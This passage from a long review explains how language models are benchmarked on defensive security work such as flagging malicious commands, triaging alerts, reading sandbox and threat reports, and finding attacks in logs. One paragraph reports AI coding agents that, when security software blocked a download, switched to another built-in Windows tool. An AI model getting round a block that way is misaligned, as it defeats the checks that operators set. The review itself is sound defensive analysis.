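Shoeb and colleagues' own system combines BERT with a network that processes individual characters and a component that takes in up to five commands from the same hour. In a test on 100 commands, it caught 94% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. They acknowledge that many of the commands resemble one another, leaving the equivalent of about 50 independent examples, and that 24% of the malicious ones share patterns with the training data. That false positive rate would be far too high for a company that runs millions of commands a day, although the harmless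 commands in this test were unusually difficult.

The security company Sophos found a similar gap in its own data, reported in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* (Gelman and Bergeron, 2025). Its command-line classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on commands from the weeks after training, but 0.61 on an expert-labelled set drawn largely from real incidents. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

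Adding harmless commands to the training data raised the classifier's AUC on the expert-labelled set to 0.89. The commands came from software that searched up to 50 million different command lines a day for unusual ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini then labelled as malicious or harmless. The unusual commands proved useful mainly as varied harmless examples, which the original training data lacked. The result is also good evidence against treating every unusual command as an attack.

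### What the surrounding records add

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike gave models more context than the command alone. They used real Windows alerts that analysts had labelled. An alert could include the command lines of the process that triggered it, its parent and its grandparent, and how common the activity was locally and worldwide.

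In one case, a rule flagged PowerPoint for process injection, in which malware hides its code inside another program. The model correctly dismissed the alert, citing PowerPoint's normal launch by a standard Windows service, how common the activity was, and two numerical ratings of zero in the alert.

Five general models without special training correctly classified about 55% to 67% of a sample of 1,000 alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 66.6%, but it recognised only 47% of the malicious alerts. Judging from the published scores, about 61% of the alerts were malicious, so always answering "malicious" would have been more accurate than one of the models and nearly as accurate as the rest. A much smaller model that Khanna and colleagues trained on several hundred thousand labelled alerts reached 82.6% accuracy on the full test set.

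Much of the useful information seems to be in a few numbers. During development, an automatic search for better instructions produced a list of fixed cut-offs, such as one for how common an activity was. With this list, the small model scored 87.5% on validation data before any training. Khanna and colleagues rejected the list because the rules were brittle and the resulting explanations did not help analysts. After all the training, the model scored only slightly higher, at 87.7% on a validation sample.

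Analysts said they would let software close alerts automatically if 98% of its confident "harmless" verdicts were correct. One system met this target on validation data, but the figure fell to 90.8% on alerts from a later week, so about one in eleven of the alerts it would have closed was malicious.

This seems to conflict with the Sophos result, in which o3-mini's "harmless" labels were nearly always right. The difference is probably in the data. Almost all unusual commands from everyday use are harmless, so a "harmless" label is usually correct even if the model misses some attacks. CrowdStrike's alerts had already triggered a detection rule, and most were malicious. Precision in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in the other.

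Newer systems also raise false alarms about legitimate administration. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that its language-model analyser sometimes mistakenly flagged harmless administration and testing code that assembles and runs system commands. Stricter prompts might catch more attacks but would probably also flag more of this code.

Normal activity is also changing. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes AI coding agents that set off rules written to detect human intruders. One agent tried to download an installer from Python's official website with a built-in Windows tool. When the security software blocked it, the agent tried a different built-in tool. Analysts used to associate such a switch with a live attacker. Sophos does not recommend exempting the agents from every rule, because some of their actions, such as decrypting saved browser credentials, are risky whoever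 starts them.

### Perplexity with a memory of earlier log entries

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) applies perplexity to logs. Its system, CAPTAIN, condenses earlier log entries into a few extra tokens and places them before the entry it is scoring. The formula is the same as for macros, except that every probability also depends on those tokens. The same entry could therefore score low after a routine login but high after a suspicious download.

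Imperiale and colleagues used GPT-2 without further training, so their scores reflect how unusual a macro is compared with the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Otsu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on harmless log entries, so its scores reflect how far an entry departs from the activity in those logs. This may be why perplexity works as the main score for log entries, when it was almost useless on its own for macros. CAPTAIN also smooths the scores over time, since attack entries tend to occur close together. Smoothing raised the average AUC from 0.889 to 0.929.

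The test used ten sets of logs from simulated attacks, with about 3.2 million entries in total. An older system called AIRTAG averaged 0.684 on lightly processed logs and scored 0.958 on short, carefully prepared entries, where CAPTAIN scored 0.983. While repeating the earlier work, Otsu and colleagues found that AIRTAG's training and test files still contained the marks identifying malicious entries, so they removed these marks for the comparison. They also changed telltale file names and addresses in the training data, because the same ones appeared in all ten sets and a model could have memorised them.

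CAPTAIN's average of 0.929 also needs correcting. In one set, harmless entries tended to have higher perplexity than the attack, giving an AUC of about 0.25. Otsu and colleagues reversed the scores for that set, which raised the AUC to 0.746, and did the same for AIRTAG wherever its AUC fell below 0.5. A defender could not do this without already knowing which entries were malicious. Without the reversals, CAPTAIN still leads, averaging about 0.88 to AIRTAG's 0.64. Otsu and colleagues attribute the low AUC to a large amount of harmless activity that appeared only in that set, and warn that a software update or a change in workload could have the same effect in a real company.

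## Can models interpret sandbox records and written threat reports?

After a detector flags a file, an analyst still has to find out what the file does. The sandbox report on a single file can exceed 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Analysts also read threat reports, in which other defenders describe malware and attackers they have studied. In the main public test, from 2025, language models answered 43–53% of the questions about threat reports completely correctly, but only 23–34% of those about sandbox reports. It is hard to tell from these scores how useful the models would be, because the test resembles an exam more than an analyst's job. Two tests from 2026 are closer to the job. In one, models extracted indicators from articles fairly reliably but were poor at identifying attackers' techniques.

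### An exam written by language models

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 609 multiple-choice questions about sandbox reports and 588 about threat reports. Meta and CrowdStrike published it in September and revised it in November.

For the sandbox questions, the testers collected common malware that attacks businesses using Windows and ran it in CrowdStrike's sandbox. The samples included ransomware, programs that steal passwords, the remote-control tool Remcos, and two kinds of malware that disable or evade security software. The testers then gave each sandbox report to a language model, Llama 3.2 90B, and told it to act as a security expert and write hard job interview questions. Another model call filtered out invalid questions, and human experts reviewed the rest and corrected them where necessary.

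The testers' simplified example includes a question about which Windows function is most typical of process injection. An analyst could answer it without opening the sandbox report. If many of the real questions are similar, the score partly measures general knowledge of malware.

The other half of the test covers 45 threat reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies, including CISA. Llama models wrote questions about them in two ways. In one, the model received a report and a topic, such as a stage of an attack, and a checking model rejected any question whose answer appeared directly in the text. In the other, the model first extracted relationships from the report, then wrote questions that required combining several of them. For example, a reader might learn on one page that a group uses a program, and on a later page that this program exploits a flaw in payroll software. The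 question could then be which department the group is likely to attack. Experts reviewed these questions too, and the testers wrote by hand a few that depended on pictures or charts.

### All the correct options and no others

A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. This is called exact match. Deason and colleagues also report a more lenient score, Jaccard similarity:

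Jaccard similarity = options in both the answer and the key ÷ options in either

Suppose a question asks what a program did in the sandbox, and the correct options are A, C and D.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 2/3 |
| A, C, D, E | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match and Jaccard scores can differ a lot. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reran the threat-report questions with GPT-4o, which scored 53.57% by exact match and 73.19% by Jaccard similarity. The answers that failed the exact match therefore had an average Jaccard similarity of about 42%, so many of them were partly right.

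Exact match is especially strict when there are many options. Deason and colleagues assume nine options per sandbox question in calculating the chance level. A model that judged each option independently would need to judge about 85–89% of options correctly to answer 23–34% of such questions perfectly. By comparison, a model that rejected every option would judge about 74% of them correctly, because most options are wrong.

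### The results and their correction

| | Sandbox reports | Threat reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact match, range across models | 23–34% | 43–53% |
| Random guessing | 0.63% | 1.7% |
| Guessing a fixed number of options | 4.3% | 2.9% |

The last row gives the expected score from picking one random option on each sandbox question and two on each threat-report question, since those questions most often have that many correct options. The models did much better than any form of guessing.

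The first version of the paper reported lower scores on the sandbox questions, about 15–28%. Deason and colleagues published corrected results after a Microsoft security team found a bug in the code for that half of the test. The old range still circulates. Cyber Security News reported it when the test came out, and a later SentinelLABS critique gives "the teens to high-20s". Anyone comparing a newer model with the 2025 results should check which version of the results is used.

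Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained less from their extra thinking than they do in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them on enough examples of security analysis. Ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could also limit the gain, since thinking for longer doesn't help a model match a wrong answer. A score for human experts would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not give one.

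Shortening the sandbox reports barely changed the models' scores. Most models scored a couple of percentage points higher with the full report, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A company with a limited budget can therefore remove much of a report before paying a model to read it. However, even the shortened reports include the sandbox's verdict, the malware family and a list of ATT&CK techniques. This means the models did not have to work out whether the file was malicious or which family it belonged to, two of the questions the wholesaler's director would ask.

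The format mattered more for threat reports. The 43–53% range is for pages given as images, and the same models scored 5–10 percentage points higher on extracted text. But extracted text can omit important information. One report showed malicious QR codes in a screenshot, and the models were asked how the attackers had first got in. All six answered correctly from the images, but only o3 did from the text. When given both, three of the six got it wrong, perhaps because they relied too much on the text.

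### Does the exam measure an analyst's work?

Deason and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because they make results easy to repeat and interpret. They concede that real tasks require free-form answers and decisions about when to act. Allowing several correct options makes guessing harder but does not make the task more realistic.

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* takes this objection further. A working analyst has to decide which of many alerts to investigate, which logs to request and when to stop, whereas in an exam somebody has already chosen the question and gathered the evidence. SentinelLABS would prefer tests that count requests for more data against a model, penalise it for ignoring important evidence and sometimes reward it for saying that it needs to check. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security products and competes with CrowdStrike,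 so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The objection is still sound, and Deason and colleagues themselves intend the scores mainly for comparing models and warn against treating them as forecasts of performance at a particular company.

SentinelLABS also says all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models. This is only partly true of CyberSOCEval, where models helped write the questions but ordinary software scores the answers. Using Meta's Llama to help write the questions could still favour Meta's models. Deason and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they used Llama alone to comply with other providers' terms of use. They hoped expert editing would reduce the bias, but do not estimate how much remains.

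The choice of samples also limits the results. All the malware ran on 32-bit Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020, though Deason and colleagues plan to add Linux and mobile devices. They argue that the results should carry over to attacks without a malicious file, because a command leaves much the same record whether a program or a person runs it. The argument is reasonable for individual events, but nobody has tested it with this exam. None of the samples were harmless programs, so the test provides no false positive rate.

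SentinelOne has since built a test closer to what its researchers recommend. *AI vs AI* (2026) describes the test's eight stages, which are based on a real investigation of fast16, a 2005 sabotage program aimed at nuclear-simulation software. New evidence repeatedly contradicts the model's earlier conclusions, and the model has to revise them. Two of the six model families tested completed the investigation, and both made real errors. This description comes from a webinar announcement, so it is weaker evidence than a full paper with published questions.

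### Few newer scores on sandbox reports

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports results from October 2026 on 478 of the sandbox questions. The models belong to the security company Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. The largest, with 800 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 29.7% by exact match. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 28.2%, and one with 4 billion scored 20.7%. The smallest model scored 17.2% in a fast mode that picks options without writing any text.

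These scores fall within or slightly below the 2025 range, but they come from fewer questions and a different set-up. They are also weak evidence of how the strongest models of December 2026 would perform, and the developers of those models do not appear to have published scores on this test. The 23–34% range from 2025 may therefore be well below what current models can do.

Some systems, such as the one described in *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026), let people decide how far to trust a reading of a sandbox report. That system was developed in a project whose partners include Romania's national cybersecurity directorate. It gives every piece of intelligence a confidence status based on the evidence, and this status determines whether security software may act on the intelligence automatically. An analyst must validate a language model's summary before anyone uses it, so a mistake in the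 summary is less likely to cause harm.

### From a threat report to a detection rule

Defenders often read threat reports to write rules that detect the same attacks on their own networks. According to *From Texts to Rules*, by Cai, Qiu and colleagues, language models have difficulty writing these rules because reports describe attacks in general terms, while rules have to match the low-level records that machines keep. For example, a report might say that attackers hid a program in a temporary folder, but a rule needs the name of the right log, the field that contains the folder and a pattern narrow enough to ignore ordinary software installers.

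Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* tests agents on the whole process. An agent receives a description of the behaviour it should detect and searches a library of 37 public threat reports. It then explores records of simulated attacks, writes and revises database queries, and submits a detection rule. The full test has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux, 17 on a Microsoft service that runs software in containers (isolated packages), and eight elsewhere in Microsoft's Azure cloud. No task uses a Windows computer, so the results are only indirect evidence about an attack like the wholesaler's.

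Each task has a score between 0 and 1. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the documentation of the test's reference version, gives the weights:

| Part of the task | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Finding relevant threat reports | 0.125 |
| Naming the right ATT&CK techniques | 0.075 |
| Finding the right logs | 0.100 |
| Running at least two successful queries | 0.050 |
| Quality of the finished rule | 0.650 |

An agent that perfectly completed every step before the rule, then wrote a rule worth 0.4, would score 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.61, so a total score of 0.61 does not mean that the rule catches 61% of attacks.

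The rule's quality score is based partly on the F1 score of the records its query returned. GPT-5-Mini scores the rest of the rule's quality and the choice of threat reports. On 20 samples that people had also rated, its scores for the rules agreed well with theirs (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation was only 0.48 for the choice of reports, which counts for much less.

In February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations, with 0.637. GPT-5 scored 0.572 at its medium reasoning setting, and o4-mini scored lowest, with 0.360. Microsoft later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 0.685. In July, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reported 72.1% for its own system, which distributes a task among several agents. Sakana AI calls this a success rate, but since the test gives partial credit, it is presumably an average score of 0.721.

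With only 50 tasks, small differences may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.562 to 0.712, which includes Mythos Preview's score. Microsoft's conclusion that too much reasoning hurts calls for the same caution. In all three generations of GPT-5, the medium reasoning setting beat the high one by only 0.01 to 0.02, less than the standard error of either score. The low setting was worse than both every time. For GPT-5.1, moving from low to medium raised the score from 0.373 to 0.513. Some extra reasoning therefore seems to help when a model has to plan and revise queries, even though it helped little in the 2025 exam.

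Average scores fell from 0.585 on Linux computers to 0.282 on the Azure cloud tasks, where an agent has to combine evidence from several logs. The cloud average covers only eight tasks, but a lower score would be expected on a harder job. Removing the tools for reading the threat reports lowered the scores of the five models tested by 0.077 to 0.150. GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model, closed about a third of its gap to GPT-5 after the testers gave it written advice from experts, with a suggested workflow, tips on the tools and some sample patterns.

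### The work of a threat-intelligence team

Before a team writes any rules, it has to decide which of the many new articles about attacks deserve attention. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a test from the daily work of such a team at a large technology company. They object to multiple choice because analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from four options. They also object to scoring summaries by word overlap with a reference text. In one trial, a sparse summary scored higher by this method than the detailed one that analysts wanted.

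The test covers three stages of the team's work: selecting articles, searching for further sources and drafting a report. The paper appeared in March 2026 but tested models that were already old: GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI models that the researchers had trained further on security data. The table gives the main results for GPT-4o and o3-mini. For the first three rows, the models read short descriptions of the articles.

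| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selecting relevant articles: precision | 36% | 40% |
| Selecting relevant articles: recall | 99% | 91% |
| Priority identical to the analysts' | 57% | 55% |
| Extracting indicators: precision | 82% | 85% |
| Identifying ATT&CK techniques: precision | 28% | 35% |
| Identifying ATT&CK techniques: recall | 23% | 18% |

Chen and colleagues consider the models' low precision in selecting articles a weakness, but the models could still save analysts time. The published rates imply that 99 of the 488 articles were relevant and that GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of the relevant ones. An analyst who trusted it would have 215 fewer articles to read and would miss one relevant article. With o3-mini, the analyst would read only 226 articles but miss nine relevant ones. When GPT-4o read the full articles instead of short descriptions, it found all 99 relevant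 articles but accepted 326 in total.

Extracting indicators was the most reliable part of drafting, but nearly one in five of the indicators GPT-4o listed was wrong (82% precision). In one case, a model listed a commit ID, which identifies a version of a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits and can look exactly alike. Chen and colleagues call the mistake a hallucination, though the model seems to have misread a real string rather than invented one. A defender who searched a company's computers for that string would probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that they were clean.

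The models did much worse at identifying the attackers' techniques. If the scores pool all the articles, GPT-4o found about 355 of the 1,565 techniques that experts had marked and listed around 920 that the experts had not. In one published error, a model gave the correct ATT&CK number with the name of a different technique, which would mislead a person who reads only the name but not affect software that reads only the number. After further training on security data, GPT-4o had lower precision and recall on this task than the original model.

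The models also wrote short accounts of how each attack happened and who was behind it. GPT-4o graded these from 1 to 5, following instructions that the researchers had adjusted until its grades agreed with experts' more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o's own accounts of how the attacks happened averaged 3.5 for accuracy, and o3-mini's averaged 4.6. For descriptions of the attackers, the averages were 1.5 and 3.7. This second comparison is doubtful because o3-mini's scores on all six criteria are within 0.001 of the retrained GPT-4o's. Two models are unlikely to get such similar scores, so one set may be a copying error.

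The company's analysts use a system that checks the models' indicators against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which collects security vendors' verdicts on files and addresses. It also gives experts a draft with citations. Chen and colleagues write that the system raised the precision of extracted indicators by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only 1.9 to 5.3 points. The 26 may be a misplaced decimal point, since the gain for GPT-4o was 2.6. For ATT&CK techniques, the system raised o3-mini's precision from 35% to 42%, but the model's recall fell from 18% to 16%.

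These averages leave out some of what analysts found useful. While researching an attack on MikroTik network devices, the system reported that many of them had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, which the attackers had exploited. The expert who reviewed the draft had read several articles on the attack but missed this detail.

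## Can models find an attack in a computer's ordinary logs?

Language models can answer questions about an attack in ordinary logs fairly well once somebody has pointed them to it. When they have to find the attack themselves, they either flag a lot of harmless activity or miss most of what the attacker did. Searching these logs is harder than reading a sandbox report, because the attack on the bookkeeper's computer left only a few records among the many from the email program, the browser and Windows.

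### Making the log short enough to read

In *HyperGLLM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues recorded 3.6 billion events on monitored computers and divided them into more than two million samples. Over 80% of the samples were longer than a million tokens, and on average less than 5% of the events in a sample were malicious. The malicious events were also scattered, so a model that read only one stretch of a sample would miss many of them. Software therefore has to shorten such a log before a general-purpose model can read it, and any method of shortening it can lose evidence.

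The simplest way is to filter the logs. In *HIDBench*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) remove repeated events, then ask a model to pick out suspicious ones from those with informative text, such as command lines. They set aside events that are hard to judge alone, such as a network connection with only an address. Removing repeats could turn a thousand failed logins into one, which looks like a typing error rather than password guessing. Setting aside connections also removes malicious ones unless a later step brings them back.

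Software can also convert the log into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and connections and whose edges are the recorded actions between them. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, treat each log entry as a subject, an action and an object. For the wholesaler, the important entries would be these:

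| Subject | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | started | PowerShell |
| PowerShell | connected to | the unfamiliar domain |
| PowerShell | wrote | the second file |
| PowerShell | started | the second file |

A graph is often much shorter than the log because many log lines can describe one action. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) reduced one three-minute recording from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. The conversion can drop useful details, and one of the models they tested did better with the original lines.

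If the graph is still too large, an investigator can start from the node that raised an alert and follow the edges in both directions:

attack subgraph = TraceBackward(alert) ∪ TraceForward(alert)

Searching backward from PowerShell leads to Word and the invoice, and searching forward leads to the second file and whatever it touched. The search needs a limit, because a few busy Windows processes are connected to almost everything, and after several steps the subgraph would cover most of the computer's activity. But a tight limit may cut off part of the attack. The search also stops wherever an edge is missing, such as the connection to the unfamiliar domain if Sysmon's network logging was off.

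Dai and colleagues' system, ANANKE, expands the graph a little at a time, using a language model to choose which new nodes to follow. On 15 attack scenarios, it had an average true positive rate of 97.1% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, compared with 79.2% and 29.1% for an older system called ATLAS. Each investigation started from an alert, so these figures do not show whether ANANKE would find an attack that nobody had noticed.

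Another option is to split the log into chunks and have the model read each separately. Anand and colleagues used chunks of 400 graph edges or 1,000 original log lines, which came to between 100,000 and 128,000 tokens. If Word starts PowerShell in one chunk and PowerShell runs the second file in the next, neither chunk contains the whole chain. Larger chunks did not reliably help. In one set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both found all five data thefts with 400-edge chunks, but only two or three with chunks of 200, 800 or 1,600 edges. With so few thefts, the difference may be due to chance. The researchers had also refined their prompts on some of these recordings, which may have favoured the 400-edge chunks they normally used.

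Zhou and colleagues avoid splitting the log into chunks by replacing its text with numbers. A neural network turns each event into a list of numbers, groups similar events and subtracts an average of the whole log. Since most of the log is harmless, this makes unusual events stand out. A language model with 3 billion parameters then names the behaviour, choosing among 62 malicious families and a harmless category. It was right for 94.65% of samples and wrongly flagged 1.67% of the harmless ones. Half of the test samples were malicious, a much higher share than in a normal office. At this rate, a company that checked 1,000 harmless logs a day would get about 17 false alarms. An analyst also could not ask the model to quote the command that looked suspicious, because the model never received the command's text.

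### Five attacks and up to 116 false alarms

AuditBench, a test that Anand and colleagues published in June 2026, has 51 scenarios, 36 with an attack and 15 with only harmless activity. The researchers recorded 25 of them on virtual machines, where they imitated known attack techniques or did ordinary things such as reading email and playing Sudoku. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

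The first of the four tasks is triage, in which the model decides whether an alert is a real attack or a false alarm. The other three are to find persistence (changes that let an attacker keep access to a computer), lateral movement (connections that give the attacker control of another computer) and exfiltration (the theft of data). The model rates how suspicious each finding is as low, medium or high, and only "high" counts as an alarm. The table shows how the five models tested, all from 2025, did on triage when the logs were converted to graphs.

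| | Own recordings: attacks caught | Own recordings: harmless chunks flagged | OpTC: attacks caught | OpTC: harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
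| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

Every model caught all five OpTC attacks, but this is much weaker evidence of skill for some models than for others. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of the recording, and each attack recording had three to seven chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time, so the Gemini models' perfect score is no evidence that they recognised anything. If the program flagged only 8%, that chance would fall to less than 1%, so the two GPT-5 models must have recognised something.

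Even the GPT-5 models would raise more false alarms than an analyst could handle. The ten harmless OpTC recordings total only 400 seconds, so 12 false alarms would be equivalent to one every 33 seconds on a single computer. Real computers would probably produce fewer, because five of the ten recordings were chosen to be difficult. Those five cover the time around events that Velox, an existing detector that doesn't use a language model, had wrongly flagged.

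The models did best on exfiltration. All five found both OpTC thefts, and the two GPT-5 models raised no false alarms. They did much worse on lateral movement. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result on OpTC, finding 7 of 19 movements but also making 30 false reports, while GPT-5 found one movement.

The published false positive rates for these tasks are shares of all log lines, so a low rate can still mean that most reports are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four persistence mechanisms in OpTC, but it also made 34 false reports. That is a false positive rate of only 0.05% because the log has 64,234 lines, yet only 4 of the model's 38 reports were correct.

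### A harmless task called "clear_logs"

To find out why the models produced so many false positives, Anand and colleagues examined the 19 that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. One harmless scheduled task was called "clear_logs" and ran a file whose name suggested that it deleted security archives. Intruders delete logs to cover their tracks, but administrators also clear old ones to save space. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence", although a name shows at most what somebody wanted a task to do.

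The order of events featured in 17 of the 19. For example, a model might flag that one Windows program had started another, which then ran a script. The bookkeeper's analyst would also rely on such a chain but, unlike the models, which had only the log, could ask whether the company's own software produces it every morning.

Some of these false positives may not be errors. Anand and colleagues found four that would be hard to judge without more context, including one in which someone had disabled system integrity checks. They kept DARPA's label of harmless, but a security team might reasonably want an alert about such a change.

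Most errors were not widely shared. About 350 false positives came from only one or two models, and the researchers suggest that combining several models could reduce false alarms. The gain for triage looks doubtful, however. In OpTC, at least four models agreed on 14 false positives, while GPT-5 alone raised 12. Requiring four votes would remove false positives more effectively in the other tasks, where only five were so widely shared, but it would also miss real attacks. Any four votes would have to include GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick, and each found just one of the 19 lateral movements in OpTC, so at most two of those movements could have received four votes.

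### The same activity in another format

Llama 4 Maverick did better with graphs than with the original log lines on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the original lines on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. On persistence, its F1 was 0.47 with graphs and 1.00 with the original lines. The comparison covers only Linux recordings, because the original Windows logs can exceed a million lines in a few minutes. In this comparison, the models produced 75 false positives, and only one appeared in both formats. This suggests that many of these alarms depended more on the format than on what happened on the computer.

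Better instructions helped with some tasks. A second prompt described typical forms of data theft and told the models to ignore system and temporary files. It raised GPT-5 mini's F1 on exfiltration from 0.12 to 0.62, and the other three models tested with both prompts also improved. On triage, the second prompt helped Llama 4 Maverick, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

Lowering the threshold was mostly not worth the extra false alarms. When "medium" ratings also counted as alarms, GPT-5 caught no more attacks on triage, and its false positive rate rose by 28 percentage points. It did find more lateral movement at the lower threshold, so a security team would have to choose the threshold separately for each model and task.

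### Windows cut around a known attack

HIDBench (Sun et al., May 2026) tests nine models, both newer and older, on host-based intrusion detection, the search for an intruder in one computer's own records. The logs come from three public collections: DARPA-E3 and DARPA-E5, which record staged attacks amid ordinary activity, and NodLink, which comes from a simulated company network.

The researchers used the official account of each attack to find its start and end, then kept a window covering the attack and an equally long period on each side of it. They filtered the window, had the model choose suspicious command lines, and expanded the graph around those. They then asked the model for an account of the attack with a list of suspicious processes, files and connections. By default, each model did this three times, and the researchers used the majority result.

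A defender can cut a window this way only if they already know when the attack took place. Live detection would mean reading the logs from every hour, nearly all of them harmless, and each extra hour adds another chance of a false alarm. Every window in the test contains an attack, so the results do not show how often a model would report an attack when there was none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that HIDBench is not a real-time detector, since it starts only after the whole window is complete.

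The windows do preserve one real difficulty, the rarity of malicious events. In one DARPA-E5 window, only three of the 61,892 events are malicious.

### Five malicious events in 100,000

The nine models had an average false positive rate of 0.128% on DARPA-E5. Suppose a log has 100,000 events, five of them malicious. At that rate, a model that catches 80% of the malicious events would flag four of them, along with about 128 harmless events.

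| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious events | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless events | 128 | 99,867 | 99,995 |

The analyst gets 132 alarms, four of them real, so precision is 3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.004%. Harmless events are so numerous that they cause almost all the alarms, so catching the fifth malicious event would barely change the precision.

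Accuracy in this example is 99.87%, which is useless as a guide. Sun and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which takes all four counts into account. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect detector scores 1, one that does no better than chance scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The detector in the example scores 0.16. When malicious events are this rare and the detector leaves most harmless events alone, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall (here √(0.03 × 0.8)), so a detector scores well only if both are high.

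The next table averages the published results over the nine models and the three windows from each collection.

| | Share of events that are malicious | Precision | False positive rate | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DARPA-E3 | 0.004–0.13% | 83% | 0.01% | 0.53 |
| DARPA-E5 | 0.005–0.05% | 15% | 0.13% | 0.24 |
| NodLink | 3.3–5.6% | 66% | 0.92% | 0.43 |

NodLink has the highest false positive rate but much better precision than DARPA-E5, because a far larger share of its events is malicious. The high precision on DARPA-E3 can also mislead. In one of its windows, every alarm GPT-4.1 raised was correct, but the MCC was only 0.25. Sun and colleagues do not report recall, but these figures imply that GPT-4.1 found about 6% of the malicious events, or four of 64. An analyst could trust those four alarms and still have little idea what the attacker had done.

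Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest MCC on all three DARPA-E5 windows, with an average precision of 33%. Orthrus, a recent detector without a language model, averaged 43% on the same collection. The comparison somewhat favors Orthrus, because it was trained on attack-free logs from the same machines, while the language models had no information about normal activity there. But a company could usually supply such logs, so defenders might have this advantage in practice.

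Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSeek's reasoning about four of the attacks. In one, it correctly identified a hijacked web server, but then treated ordinary mail processes as suspicious when they had only been running at the same time. Expanding the graph can cause such errors because it adds harmless neighbours along with the rest of the attack. Removing all of those neighbours would not solve the problem, because the model needs some of them to interpret the attack.

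### Hunting without an alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could find attacks in Windows logs without an alert or a question to start from. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, queried it, and had to flag the exact time of every malicious event. The researchers built 26 simulated campaigns from recordings of real attack techniques and changed the dates and names so that a model could not simply recall them.

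To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic (a broad attacker goal, such as stealing passwords). Chona and colleagues consider this the minimum for using a model without supervision. None of the five models passed in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reaching that threshold on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did not reach it on any. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 3.8% of the malicious events.

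The models would probably do better in an investigation than the 3.8% figure suggests, because one action can leave hundreds of log records, and an analyst who finds a few can often work out the rest. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a higher but still failing average success rate of 46%, which must measure something broader than individual events.

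The answer key also favours conventional software, because Chona and colleagues derived it from detection rules written in Sigma, a public format. A program that ran the same rules would presumably find most of the events without a language model. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks that no rule covers, where a model would be most useful. Kumar is also the chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and benefits if customers believe that a general-purpose model is not enough. These concerns do not account for the result, because a model that had found the attacks reliably would have scored well under the same rules.

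### Questions that contain a clue

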